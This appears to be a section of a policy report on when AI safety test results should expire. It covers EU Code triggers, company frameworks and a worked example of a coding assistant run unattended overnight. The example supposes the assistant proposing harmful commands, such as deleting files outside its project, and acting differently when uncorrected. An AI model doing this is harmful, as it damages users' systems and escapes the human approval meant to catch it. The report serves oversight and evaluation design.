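The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists detailed conditions that trigger a re-test. Companies can choose to follow the Code to comply with the AI Act, and this chapter covers only the most advanced models. The chapter's chairs said in a statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the underlying obligations. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

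Before releasing a model, a company has to explain to the Commission's AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable. It also has to list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, so each company writes some of its own triggers. The company must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code gives these examples:

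- One of the listed conditions has occurred.
- The model's abilities or behaviour have changed, for instance through further training, extra tools or more computing power per task.
- People use the model differently, or companies have built it into different systems.
- The model or a similar one was involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New developments have undermined the external validity of the tests, meaning how well their results predict behaviour outside the test.

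A company must also update the report on its most capable models every six months. It can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if the company will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed.

If a company deliberately changes a model that is on the market, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For other triggers, it has "a reasonable amount of time". The Code's definition of use includes a company's own use, but the stricter deadline applies only to changes that reach the market. A company could therefore let its staff run a model overnight before it finished updating the report, although it would still have to judge the risk acceptable.

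The Code also requires lighter tests at points that each company chooses, based for example on time, user access or new tools. These are necessary because full tests are slow. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most full tests, and a company that changed its harness every week would make about four changes in that time. A lighter test can use a sample of old tasks to check whether an update has damaged an existing use, but it can't replace a test of a new use.

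These triggers have two weaknesses. The company itself decides whether a change is material, and customers have no duties under the Code. If a customer switches off the approval step in its own product, the model's developer has to discover this through monitoring.

### Company policies and NIST's drafts

AI companies' policies rely heavily on capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks abilities that could lead to severe harm. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, an ability rated "High" requires safeguards before deployment, and one rated "Critical" requires them during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, management decides, and new data can reopen an assessment.

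A capability trigger can work quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after a few days of internal tests, the company concluded it could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, which was still unreleased. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites this finding and the Hugging Face attack as reasons for stronger safeguards. OpenAI then began to rewrite the framework.

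OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a trigger based on use. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment, and another before it moves to outside users. But these stages are broad. A coding product that customers already use stays in the same stage when OpenAI removes an approval step, so these reviews alone would not catch the change.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines capability thresholds with Risk Reports, in which the company assesses its models' dangers, and provides for external review. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short Swedish summary of a Financial Times story, reports that Anthropic activated part of the policy in November 2026.

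Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers unreleased models and describes a review before internal deployment. For some kinds of misaligned behaviour, it considers catastrophic harm less likely from outside use than from internal use, which is a strong reason to make internal use a trigger for expiry. However, thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin has criticised the company's separate compliance framework for having no binding provisions on internal deployment.

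Business Standard reports that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes model evaluations, but that doesn't show what would trigger a review of an old result or whether internal use counts.

NIST, the US standards agency, published two drafts in 2026. Both are guidance, so neither obliges anyone to repeat a test. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces voluntary practices for benchmark tests. The other draft, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), gives organizations a four-stage method for building their own tests.

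| Source of the rule | Triggers | Who decides | Does internal use count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Date, capability, incident and change of use | The company, which reports to the AI Office | Yes, but with a looser deadline |
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds and a review before internal deployment | Anthropic, with provision for external review | Yes |
| OpenAI | Capability thresholds, new data and a move to wider deployment | Management, with advice from an internal group and oversight by a board committee | Yes |
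| NIST's drafts | None that bind anyone | The organization that runs the test | The organization can choose |

The triggers also change. Anthropic's version history lists four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, and a fifth took effect in July. Some of these revisions changed capability thresholds. A company may have good reasons to correct a badly chosen threshold, but a reader needs to know which version applied to a result, because "below the threshold" may mean something different a few months later.

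### A coding assistant that starts to work overnight

In June, the company from the earlier example wants its coding assistant to work for eight hours a night without approval. The model is the same, nothing has gone wrong and the March results are only three months old. A capability threshold, an incident rule or an expiry date would therefore not detect this change, but the entries on supervision and length of run would.

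Suppose the March test had 400 tasks with 20 commands each. Four of the 8,000 commands, or one in 2,000, were harmful, such as commands to delete files outside the project. The evaluator also planted 100 harmful commands to see whether programmers would notice them, and the programmers stopped 90. If they miss one harmful command in ten, one would run about once in 20,000 commands, or in about 0.1% of 20-command sessions.

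At night, the assistant runs 400 commands and nobody checks them. If it proposes harmful ones as often as before, the chance of at least one per night is:

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Removing approval multiplies the risk by about 10, and the longer run multiplies it by nearly 20. The estimate is rough because it is based on four harmful commands, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 5% to 40%. The assistant may also behave differently when nobody corrects its early mistakes.

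The March results lapse to different degrees:

| March result | Does it count for overnight runs? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Success on short programming tasks | Only as a minimum requirement | The test had no long tasks |
| Harmful commands proposed | As a starting estimate | Nobody corrects the assistant during the night |
| Harmful commands carried out | No | The rate depended on programmers who stopped them |
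| Refusals of requests to write malware | Provisionally, until a paired test | Refusals may not carry over to long runs |
| Time saved per task | No | Programmers spent part of that time approving commands |
| Audit of the answers and graders | Yes, for the same tasks | It does not depend on supervision |

All of these results still count for programmers who approve every command.

The company should begin with the checks that are quick and could prevent the most damage:

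1. Try to reach the internet, other projects and stored passwords from the assistant's environment. This takes minutes.
2. Run the assistant for 20 nights' worth of work on a copy of the project. If the 18% estimate is right, there is a 98% chance of seeing at least one harmful command.
3. Repair what went wrong, then run a larger test. About 300 overnight runs without a harmful command would give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of nights include one.
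4. Have the project's maintainers review a sample of the finished work.

Meanwhile, the assistant could work at night on a copy of the project without network access or passwords, and a programmer could review its changes each morning. This permission should expire too, perhaps after four weeks, or the company may keep the temporary arrangement and never finish the test.

Even a 1% chance of a harmful command per overnight run may be too high. If 50 programmers each leave an assistant running overnight, the company could expect a harmful command every two nights. A large increase in the number of users is therefore a sensible condition for a result to expire, even if each person uses the assistant in the same way as before.

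### Cost and incentives

The 300 overnight runs would take 2,400 hours, or five days on 20 parallel copies. Reviewing the logs would take a person another 150 hours, at half an hour each. Safeguards during use also cost money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter requirements slow its releases.

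A company may also save money by skipping a test that would benefit society. Suppose a re-test costs $60,000 and has a 5% chance of preventing $4 million of damage. The expected benefit is $200,000, so the test is worth doing. But if customers and outsiders would bear three-quarters of the damage, the company's own expected benefit is only $50,000, less than the test costs. Liability or a binding rule could give the company a financial reason to run the test.

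Companies that write their own triggers can also make them too narrow. Business Standard reports that much safety testing still happens inside the companies that develop the models, even though technology companies have called for independent assessments. A fixed date, as in Euro NCAP's three-year cycle, leaves less room for judgement. But it can create paperwork for systems that have hardly changed, and it comes too late when a new feature changes how people use a system the next day.

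Buyers want numbers they can compare, which gives companies another reason not to change a test. If one supplier tests its assistant with a person approving its actions and another tests unattended overnight runs, the two failure rates don't show which assistant is safer. NIST's method for tailor-made tests could make this problem worse, although the results should be more relevant to each organization. A buyer can ask every supplier for one test under shared conditions and another in the mode the buyer plans to use.

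Expiry conditions can make an honest supplier look worse, because a supplier that lists eight reasons to repeat its test may seem less reliable than a rival that lists none. Buyers could correct this by refusing to rely on any score that comes without expiry conditions.

### Outside evaluators

The EU Code requires companies to use independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff, with two exceptions. One applies if a company searches early and still can't find anyone qualified, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This exception is practical because evaluators are in short supply, but it means outside review may be missing where expertise is scarcest.

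The other exception covers models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the assessed model on relevant lightweight benchmarks. An outdated benchmark could therefore help exempt a model from outside testing. The Code reduces this risk by also requiring that the company foresee no materially different way the new model could cause harm.

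Funding is another obstacle. Tabassi and colleagues doubt that grants alone can sustain outside evaluators and call for experiments with other ways to fund them. If AI companies pay instead, evaluators may hesitate to publish results that could lose them the next contract. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial dependence on the company. It also bars companies from retaliating against evaluators who test released models under its access rules and follow certain conditions, but neither provision gives evaluators another source of income.

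According to thezvi, METR questioned how Anthropic reached the conclusion in its Risk Report but agreed that the risk was low. However, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that these reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. An outside reviewer who sees only a finished report can check its reasoning but may not learn that staff have started to use the model in a new way.

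Government testing could avoid some of these conflicts of interest. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The programme will initially focus on models that process images and text, so it won't yet help much with overnight agents. Hidden data protects against contamination, but a hidden test can still become outdated when the way people use AI changes.

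### Contracts that reopen old results

A buyer who can't choose the tests may still be able to negotiate what happens when one proves faulty. The commentary in SC Media recommends contracts that require testers to report such faults and trace the affected runs. To avoid a warning for every small bug, the duty would cover only material defects in a configuration that the customer's runs had used. The notice would list the affected runs, their dates, the control that failed and any evidence still missing.

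The main objection is practical, since testers delete old logs, change settings without recording which runs used them, and may have separate teams for running tests and maintaining the harness. SC Media answers that a contractual right would push testers to keep these records before anyone needs them. The EU Code requires companies to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least 10 years after a model's release, but companies have to provide these to the AI Office, not to buyers.

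A buyer who knows which runs were affected still doesn't know what a sound test would have found. Somebody would have to repeat the test to find out, and the developer may have withdrawn the old model by then. A contract should therefore specify who pays for a repeat and what happens if one is impossible. Small buyers may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, and testers will probably charge more for including them.

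These clauses concern faults in the test, so they wouldn't protect a buyer whose supplier changes the product. The company with the coding assistant would also need its supplier to give notice before adding tools, changing the harness or making approval optional. The supplier could reasonably refuse to delay every update for one customer. As a compromise, it could keep new permissions off until the customer turns them on, so the company has time to test them first.
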